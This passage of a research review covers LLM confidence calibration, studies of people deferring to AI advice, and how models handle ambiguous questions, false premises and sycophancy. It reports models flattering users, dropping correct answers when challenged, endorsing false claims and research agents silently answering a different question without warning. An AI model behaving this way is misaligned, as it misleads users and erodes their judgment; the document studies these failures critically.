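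| Reward for right answers only | 64% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

RLCR more than halved calibration error on mathematics without reducing accuracy. The improvement was smaller on other subjects, where the error was still large at 0.31. Four other methods that train confidence had errors of 0.12 to 0.28 on mathematics and 0.24 to 0.48 on other subjects.

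The gains are limited partly because a model learns only from the confidence figures it produces during training. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other small models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many were wrong. Low figures were so rare that the reward had little chance to reinforce them. After RLCR, the model's success rate was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 10% lower.

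Wang and colleagues therefore added a preliminary stage, CalibSFT, which teaches the model to use the whole scale. They sampled 50 answers to each question and scored each one 100% if right and 0% if wrong. An answer's target confidence was the average of its score and the model's success rate on that question. If the model got a question right 30 times out of 50, the target was 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones, which averages out to the 60% success rate. They then trained the model on equal numbers of answers at each target level. For wrong answers, they trained it only on the confidence figure, to avoid teaching it bad reasoning.

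Starting from CalibSFT improved average calibration and discrimination for all five methods, on mathematics and on other subjects. It also helped RLCR on a second small model, Gemma4-E2B. All of these tests used questions whose answers software could mark right or wrong. Because every answer must be marked this way to calculate the reward, the reward is much harder to apply to legal advice or a business plan.

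## How people judge a model's confidence and when they defer to it

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence rating, so readers form their own impression of how sure the model is. They base it on the length and tone of the explanation, the speed of the reply and what they already believe about computers. Researchers have compared these impressions with the models' probabilities and tested what people do when the answer is wrong.

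### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can judge an answer from the model's explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities, using the P(True) method for trivia. The models then explained their answers in their usual style. The 122 participants each read 40 explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's probabilities.

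The table gives the AUROC for both sources of confidence.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers did only slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, since readers' estimates for GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of about 0.29, much higher than the model's own. On multiple-choice questions, the readers' errors were mostly overestimates.

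The choice of questions probably widened the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A reader who expected the models to be as accurate as on an ordinary test would have overestimated them, even with sound judgment. The readers' low AUROC is harder to explain this way, because it depends only on how they ranked the answers.

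After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants answered the question themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on that subject.

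### Longer explanations and hedged ones

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. The model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and gave a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Readers were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more confidence. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Both are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence.

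To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" with a low probability. In these cases, both gaps narrowed for all three models. This was a simulation, since no participant used a system whose hedges were consistently reliable. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. Outside the experiment, a reader warned that an answer is doubtful could look it up.

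### Speed, ease and belief in the machine

People also judge a machine's confidence by how it behaves and by how capable they assume it is. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) report seven preregistered experiments with 506 people in total. In the first, participants watched an agent decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. The agent was supposedly another person in some rounds and a robot in others, but the same rules generated both agents' choices and response times.

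Participants gave higher ratings when the agent answered quickly. They also gave higher ratings on easier tasks, but only when the agent was right. The robot's average rating was 54 and the person's was 46, even though their behavior was matched. The gap was smaller (63 against 59) when the agents chose which of two countries had the larger population. There was no overall gap when the agents named the emotion on a face, which people may not expect computers to do well.

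Another experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause such differences. Participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. The researchers then made both algorithms 65% accurate, but participants still rated the one with the better record as slightly more confident (59 versus 55).

These beliefs also affected decisions. In one experiment, participants made a choice, saw an adviser's choice and could then change their own. When the two choices differed, the odds of switching were about four times as high with advice from a "computer algorithm" as with advice from "another participant", although the two advisers were equally accurate.

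None of these agents was a chatbot, and the gap in ratings shrank as people watched an agent longer. Speed is probably an even weaker cue with chatbots, whose response times depend partly on how busy the servers are.

### Following wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning about it. They tested the idea in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, including a small online replication.

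Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

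In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% of the puzzles the chatbot got right and 32% of those it got wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

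In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they were right. In both experiments, everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle.

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Solved without chatbot | Solved with access |
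|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 93% | 80% | 46% | about 51% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 47% | 52% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67% | 72% | 33% | 39% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 42% | 50% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 64% | 63% |

The time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot but did not significantly change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. Right advice reduced the effect of the time limit. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles with right advice fell from 80% to 71%. Among those who used it once or never, overall accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. People chose how often to use the chatbot, so other differences between the groups may contribute to the smaller drop.

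Payment and feedback made people more selective. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, and also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the payment or the feedback mattered more. These participants still solved fewer puzzles when wrong advice was available (46%) than when they had no chatbot (64%).

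Access to the chatbot also raised confidence. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence in their answers was 65% without it and 77% with it, while accuracy rose by only about 5 percentage points. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and it was about the same whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. Still, a rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right.

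Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot, got a wrong answer and followed it. People surrendered in 73% of the cases in which the chatbot gave them a wrong answer. In 20% they rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, and in 7% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

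This measure does not distinguish people who weighed the justification and found it convincing from people who copied the answer without reading the justification. The wrong advice was also the intuitive answer, and people without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the advice would probably have made a mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. In the first experiment, having wrong advice available lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, although people consulted the chatbot on only 53% of those puzzles. If there was no effect on the puzzles where people did not consult the chatbot, the advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did.

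### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little online text covers such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

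Experiments 1a and 1b compared people who could ask the AI for advice with people who could not. The next three added a condition in which participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
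|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When people were given AI advice, they almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for it. They also gave fewer right answers, so the advice must have led some people away from right answers they would otherwise have given.

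Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without payment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. People without AI abstained more often, which could have lowered their average, but this explains little of the gap. Even if they rated every "I don't know" at zero, their confidence in their other answers would have averaged only about 36.

Payment helped somewhat. In experiments 2 and 3, participants asked for advice less often when money was at stake, and in all three experiments with payment, people with AI got more answers right. In experiments 3 and 4, people with AI also abstained more, but still far less than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but they found no sign of this.

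The payment rule is equivalent to the penalty of L = 1 in the earlier discussion of guessing, so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 3, the paid participants without AI lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions, while those with AI lost about 36 cents. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

### Whether deferring is reasonable

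Both teams made the AI wrong far more often than users would expect. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model could not answer, and they argue that, because its advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation. But participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail. Under the payment rule, answering every question was a sensible choice for anyone who thought the AI was right 60% of the time.

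Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a system that performs better can be the best policy. Their data support this, because people did so poorly on the puzzles alone that even a chatbot that was wrong half the time helped. Access to it raised average accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points in every condition except the one with payment and feedback, where it made almost no difference.

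The rate at which people follow wrong advice is therefore not enough by itself to show that they defer too much. Suppose people consult a chatbot on 1,000 questions and follow right and wrong advice at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 399 | 37 |
| 95% | 40 | 69 |

With the same habits, people underrely on the more accurate chatbot more than they overrely on it. In practice, they might follow a better chatbot more readily, and so reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones.

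People also defer too little in studies with more accurate advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of cases, so always following it would have led to the appropriate choice 75% of the time. Participants given a single overall recommendation chose appropriately 62% of the time. Splitting the advice by type of input and adding explanations raised this to 67%, but only because people followed the AI more often. They were no better at telling good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis regard always following an accurate system as mere compliance, not appropriate reliance, though here it would have led to more appropriate choices than the participants' attempts to be selective.

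*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from several AI systems. The teams failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of cases where it could have helped, and gave up correct answers for wrong advice in 1.7% of cases where they had started out right. Agreement strongly affected both rates. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had started out right switched to it more than 10% of the time. When one AI backed a team's own wrong answer, the team missed the correct advice 64.5% of the time.

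### Confident errors and missing doubts

People followed wrong advice 80% of the time, and right answers about films fell by two-thirds, but these figures don't estimate everyday harm or show that people defer irrationally. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that his experiments demonstrated the phenomenon cleanly but didn't cover the full range of AI use. Records of real conversations and trials with physicians are better evidence of what happens in practice.

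The result for payment and feedback is harder to explain as sensible deference. Participants learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, and they solved 64% of the puzzles alone, so a chatbot that was right half the time was less reliable than their own reasoning. They still followed 58% of its wrong answers. But they had at most six puzzles to learn how unreliable it was, and some would have made the same mistakes without it.

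The objection applies less to the finding about confidence in wrong answers, because even well-calibrated users may not know which answers are wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants were about as sure of their answers when the advice was wrong as when it was right, and Steyvers and colleagues' readers could barely tell right explanations from wrong ones. Users of a more accurate chatbot would probably believe its remaining errors just as firmly.

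The size of the increase in confidence is less certain, because users who expect an AI to be accurate will naturally feel surer of its answers. Some evidence of excess confidence comes from outside these two sets of experiments. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, reports that people who used ChatGPT for logical reasoning overestimated how well they had done.

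The finding that people say "I don't know" less often also holds up, as an effect of having an answer available. It appeared in all five experiments, including the one in which participants received the advice without asking for it. Abstaining less is reasonable when the AI is usually right, but users who can't tell a guess from a well-founded answer will also stop abstaining on questions where the AI is guessing. Someone who admits to not knowing has a reason to look the answer up, and a plausible wrong answer removes it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether abstention falls as far when the AI is usually right. Their participants also saw only questions about films, and the payments were small.

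## Assumptions that an answer leaves unstated

Each puzzle and film question in those experiments had one right answer, but many everyday questions don't. The answer to "How long do I have to appeal?" varies by country and court, and a chatbot may reply with a number of days without mentioning which court it applies to. The number can be correct for that court but useless to a user whose case is in another. The choice of court is then a hidden assumption, a premise that the answer depends on but leaves unstated.

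All answers rest on unstated assumptions, most of them harmless. An assumption deserves attention if it could easily be false and the answer would change if it were.

### Four kinds of hidden assumption

| Kind | Example question | What the answer may assume |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact, filled in silently | "How long do I have to appeal?" | The country, the court and the type of decision |
| A false premise, accepted | "Which vitamin cures shingles fastest?" | That some vitamin cures shingles |
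| A default about audience, purpose or values | "Is this a good pension plan?" | That the user prefers growth to safety |
| The user's own view, taken as a guide | "I'm sure the limit is 60 days, isn't it?" | That the user is right |

A question is underspecified if its right answer depends on facts the user has not given. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts such questions by the kind of fact that is missing. "Who was the president?" lacks a year, and "Who played Annie?" lacks a version, since different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. A question about when a television series starts may lack a country. In professional work, the missing fact is often a program's version or a patient's age.

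If a question rests on a false premise, extra detail doesn't help, because the question has no good answer as it stands and the user needs a correction. When a model assumes an audience, purpose or set of values, it is guessing what the user wants from the answer, so two people in identical circumstances may need different replies. The user can also supply too much information. When a prompt includes an opinion and the model takes it as a guide, the answer shifts towards that opinion, even if the model would have answered a neutral question correctly. Researchers call this sycophancy.

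### Why calibration does not catch them

Suppose a model reads the question about appeals as one about civil cases in the user's own country, and that this reading is right with a probability of 0.6. Given that reading, its answer is 95% reliable. If an answer to the wrong question is of no use, the chance that the answer serves the user is

p(right reading) × p(right answer, given that reading) = 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57

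A model that states 95% confidence here can be perfectly calibrated, because 95% of such answers are correct for the question as the model read it. But only 57% are useful to the users who asked. Most calibration tests can't detect this difference because their questions each have a single agreed reading. Improving the model's knowledge of the law until its reliability rose from 95% to 100% would raise the chance of a useful answer only from 57% to 60%, while finding out which court the user means would raise it to 95%.

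Asking a model the same question several times reveals an unstated assumption only if the model interprets the question differently from one attempt to the next. If it uses the most likely interpretation every time, all the answers will agree.

Confidence gives little protection against sycophancy either. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly models held an answer before a user objected to it. When the objection named an alternative answer, most models that had gone through the later stages of training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

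### Missing facts that models fill in

Researchers were already studying underspecified questions before chatbots became popular. In 2020, Sewon Min and colleagues built AmbigQA, a collection based on real search queries, and found that over half of the queries they examined had several plausible answers.

Su and Cardie gave ten models, all now old, 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous. But when asked to respond to the questions themselves, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. The models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

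The paper's title overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity that they didn't mention in their answers. Several models also labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous when they had no passages to read, so part of their apparent skill came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous.

In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) estimated how much answers suffer when users leave information out of their questions. They took 653 questions with photographs from Korean online forums, such as a picture of a ceiling fitting with the words "How do I remove this?", and wrote a second version of each that spelled out the missing information. The rewriting raised GPT-5's score on a checklist of what a good answer should contain from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search, which can't retrieve what the user has in mind,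 raised GPT-5's score on the original questions by 7.6 points, slightly less than the 9.6 points it gained from rewriting without search.

However, some of the gain came because the rewritten questions described what the photographs showed, as well as clarifying the asker's intent. One of them named a video game that the original had left the model to recognise. The smaller models probably benefited most from this added knowledge.

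### Well-cited reports on a different question

A model that misreads a request wastes more time when it works for long before replying. Deep research agents plan a series of searches, read what they find and write a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues tested what such agents do with incomplete requests.

Three junior researchers used an agent in their own work for two weeks and rewrote any request that had produced an unsatisfactory report. In 176 cases, the final request contained information that the first had lacked. The first request had left out the scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%, and some requests had left out more than one of these.

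The team then removed the same kinds of detail from 886 questions in three published test sets and gave both versions to three agents. A language model graded every report from 0 to 1 on how well it met the needs stated in the complete question. The arrows in the table run from the complete question to the version with all three kinds of detail removed. The last two columns show how the agents responded to the reduced version.

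| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench | Asked the user | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.46 → 0.26 | up to 1% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.21 | 13–18% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.84 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 | up to 2% | 80–93% |

Removing only the scope, or only the technical terms, also lowered most scores significantly. Removing preferences usually had a smaller effect.

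Cited documents supported the claims attached to them about as often when the question was incomplete as when it was complete. For GPT-5.4, the share was 69% with incomplete questions and 71% with complete ones. For DR Tulu, it was about 50% with both. Checking the sources would therefore not have revealed that many of the reports on incomplete questions addressed a broader question or a different one.

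One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When the researchers replaced the name of a species with "a fungus" in another question, the report strayed into a different group of fungi. But removing a detail doesn't always lower the score. When a question about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema left out the severity, the report still scored 1.0 because it covered severe cases.

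The sharp falls in the table come from questions stripped of nearly all specifics, which no agent could have reconstructed. An agent that stops to ask also covers none of the points a grader looks for, so some of GPT-5.4's loss may reflect good behaviour. The agents rarely gave any warning, which is more worrying. Wen and colleagues also found that incomplete requests led the agents to use more search terms that came from neither the user nor the documents they had read, which suggests they filled the gaps from their training.

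### False premises

Early tests in 2023 used questions that contained a false assumption, and models had trouble spotting it. In 2024, Navreet Kaur and colleagues showed that models agreed with false health claims more often when the user presupposed them more strongly.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, repeated that test with newer models and about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five increasingly strong requests: a neutral question, one expressing a tentative belief in the claim, one presupposing that evidence for it existed, a request for an article supporting it, and a demand for such an article with citations.

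Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate. At the most insistent level, the failure rate rose to between 37% and 70%. These higher rates partly reflect instruction-following, since a model that writes a one-sided article on request has not necessarily accepted the claim, though someone reading the article may still believe it.

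Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2% to 11%, but it also made the models take a definite side more often. In 57% of the 240 failures the researchers examined by hand, the reasoning trace contained expressions of doubt, but the model still supported the false claim.

A model can also object to premises that are true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods which do better on false premises tend to do worse on ordinary questions, because their fact-checking step also rejects true premises. This problem is harder to see on test sets, where false premises are far more common than in real users' questions. If 50 of 1,000 questions contain a false premise, a checker that catches 80% of them and wrongly objects to 10% of the rest will make 40 useful corrections and 95 mistaken ones.

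Qwen3-8B, one of the models Sathyanathan and colleagues tested, shows the same trade-off. Reasoning raised its accuracy on false claims from 55% to 67% but lowered it on true ones from 77% to 70%. On those figures, reasoning improves the model's overall accuracy only if more than about a third of the claims it is given are false.

Some newer models are much better at rejecting nonsensical premises. BullshitBench consists of questions that sound technical but mean nothing, and measures how often a model clearly objects. Arena, a site that ranks models, lists scores from 2% to 91% for 88 models and settings, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the top and other Claude models in the next ten places. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, before the autumn of 2025 models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time. A plausible falsehood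 is harder to catch than nonsense, so these scores are weak evidence of how a model handles an outdated drug guideline or a repealed law.

### Defaults about audience, purpose and values

Defaults are the hardest assumptions to test because graders need to know what a particular user wanted. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used writing tasks that 266 professionals in 25 fields had described in detail. They gave GPT-4o the goal and facts of each task but withheld the field's usual procedure and the document's required form, the kind of thing a colleague would know without being told. Its drafts met only 40% to 46% of the requirements, depending on the field.

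In the deep research experiment, by contrast, removing the user's preferences did little harm. The two results are compatible because Wen and colleagues removed a sentence or two about criteria or format and graded mostly on content, while Huang and colleagues graded drafts against the specifications they had withheld. A default therefore matters most when the user needs a particular type of document or a recommendation that depends on how they weigh cost, risk and effort.

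### Sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes three forms of sycophancy. In the factual form, a model changes its answer because the user pushes back. The change is "regressive" if a right answer becomes wrong and "progressive" if a wrong one becomes right. In the second form, the model echoes the user's opinion on a matter of taste or politics. In the third, social sycophancy, the model protects the user's self-image, for example by approving of how the user treated a friend.

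Ethan Perez and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention by showing that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then linked it to human raters' preference for agreement, as *FIGS* (2026) recounts. Yao and colleagues examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. They found that the tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent right after pretraining but present in every version that had later training.

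A challenge can change a model's answer even if it contains no argument. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which models changed 46% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven classification tasks. If a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and then reverses 46% of its answers regardless of whether they are right, it will lose about 37 right answers and gain about 9. It will end up with about 52, close to the 50 expected from random guessing.

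*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes the largest recent study of social sycophancy, which Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. The study compared how 11 models and people replied to real requests for personal advice. People approved of what the user had done in 39% of cases, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. (English-language reports give the figure as "49% more often", but Lee argues that only percentage points fit the published averages.) The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit posts in which most human commenters had blamed the writer.

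The same team tested the effects of sycophancy in experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more certain that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. On one exploratory measure, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the comparison group.

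To measure sycophancy, Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and selected those in which people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, hold a position when challenged and praise ideas only as much as they deserved. Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) on his blog, that it found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. After Anthropic changed the training, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance.

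The 9% is compatible with the results in *Science* because the two studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues counted how often a model approved of the user's conduct and compared that with how often people did, while Anthropic's classifier judged whether the agreement was excessive. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that even the phrasing of a prompt can change the measured rate substantially, yet benchmarks fix the wording of the user's objection and the number of turns. A falling rate on one test is therefore better evidence of progress than a low rate on it.

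Sycophancy also differs from politeness and from justified agreement. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study from October 2026 in which four researchers found separate patterns inside models for flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement. They could strengthen or weaken each with little effect on the other two. Developers might therefore be able to reduce sycophantic agreement without making a model argumentative.

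However, users may not welcome such a model. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 adults chose what to do in a social dilemma and then read a chatbot's view. Agreement made them more confident in their choice. Disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence, and it made them less interested in using AI for such conversations. The dilemmas had no right answer, so participants were not wrong to keep their opinions. But this difference means that a user who hears both kinds of reply will tend to grow more confident.

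### Asking, assuming or answering for each case

A model that notices a gap can ask a clarifying question, state an assumption and proceed, or give a separate answer for each case. The choice depends on what an interruption costs and what a wrong reading costs. Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading is right, C the cost of acting on a wrong reading and c the cost of a question. Answering without comment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so asking is cheaper if

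(1 − p) × C > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/C

If a wrong reading is ten times as bad as asking a question, the model should ask whenever p is below 0.9. For the appeal deadline, where p is 0.6 and a mistake could lose the case, it clearly should ask. For the opening date of a film, a wrong reading might be only twice as bad as asking, so the threshold is 0.5 and the model should answer.

Stating the assumption reduces the expected harm from a wrong reading, because some users will notice the mismatch. If half of them do, and they can correct the request with almost no effort, the expected harm is halved. In the example where a wrong reading is ten times as bad as asking a clarifying question, proceeding then becomes the better choice once p exceeds 0.8. Stating the assumption and proceeding suits questions with one dominant reading and a short answer. It works badly for a report that takes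 half an hour to produce, because correcting the request means doing all the work again, and it fails if the user doesn't understand the assumption well enough to object.

Answering for each case works best when there are two or three cases, each with a brief answer, and the user can tell which one applies. It also helps people who would rather not disclose a medical or legal detail. But the ambiguous questions that Su and Cardie used averaged 4.3 readings each, and an answer that covers them all may make it hard to find the one the user needs. A clarifying question is useless if the user doesn't know the missing fact either. For example, someone unsure which court made a decision needs to be told where on the letter to find its name.

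The deep research agents that stated an assumption did not score better for it, and in three of four conditions their reports lost more quality than those of agents that showed no sign of noticing a gap. This is only weak evidence against stating assumptions, because agents may have noticed mainly the worst gaps. The grading also gave no credit for warning the reader, which is the main benefit of stating an assumption.

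### What clarifying questions do to the user

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether clarifying questions affect how carefully people read the answer. The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat, each with three firm requirements. Half of the participants received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, which the recommendation then followed. In both groups, one of the three recommendations met all the requirements and the other two each broke one.

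| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted sound recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the flaw in a flawed recommendation | 38% | 30% |

The difference in naming the flaw could be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they did not report more trust in the assistant. They accepted more of both the sound and the flawed recommendations. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people who had answered questions were hardly any better at telling sound recommendations from flawed ones.

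People also accepted flawed recommendations more often when the flaw concerned a topic that a question had covered (60%) than when it concerned another topic (43%). In one scenario, the assistant asked whether users wanted to install a lock themselves, then recommended a suitable one that would arrive in two weeks, although they needed it within one. People may have felt that settling one preference settled the whole topic.

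Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. When the assistant asked no questions, it picked preferences at random, so participants had good grounds to ask for changes even to sound recommendations. The stakes were also imaginary, and the flaws were violations of stated requirements rather than factual errors, for which the results may differ. The experiment shows that a clarifying question can correct the assistant's reading of a request while making errors in the answer easier to miss, but it doesn't show that assistants should stop asking.

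### Training models to ask

Huang and colleagues used their professional writing tasks to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to ask for missing information. The model received only the goal and the facts, and could ask up to five questions of a second language model, which played the user and had the full description. A question scored one point if answering it required any of the hidden information, and zero otherwise. GPT-4o then wrote the document from the conversation.

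The documents met 65% of the requirements when the trained model asked the questions, compared with 50% for the same model before training and 51% for GPT-4o. Models trained to imitate invented example conversations did worse, at 46% and 47%. Human judges also preferred the trained model's questions and the resulting outlines to those of o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model.

The simulated user always knew the answer and never grew impatient, and the reward included no penalty for taking up the user's time. The training therefore taught the model what to ask, but not when to stop asking or when to proceed without asking. Wen and colleagues argue that agents also need to learn which missing information they can find by searching more and which only the user can provide.

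### Prompts that bring assumptions out

Experiments give the most support to stating the scope and the exact technical terms in the request. Removing them lowered the quality of the deep research reports, and adding missing details improved the answers to the Korean questions. A request about the appeal would therefore name the country, the court, the type of decision and the date it arrived.

A neutral question is also safer than an assertion. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models agreed more with false claims the more strongly the prompt presupposed them. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher for statements than for questions, and higher still with first-person wording. Asking "What is the time limit?" is therefore better than saying "I believe the limit is 60 days." Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor test because it can lead the model to change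 right answers as well as wrong ones.

Evidence partly supports asking a model "Could this question mean more than one thing?" before asking for the answer. In Su and Cardie's experiment, models recognised many ambiguous questions when asked directly, but they also labelled some clear questions ambiguous. The experiment didn't test whether asking this first led to better answers.

Other prompts are plausible but untested in these studies:

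- "What would change this answer?"
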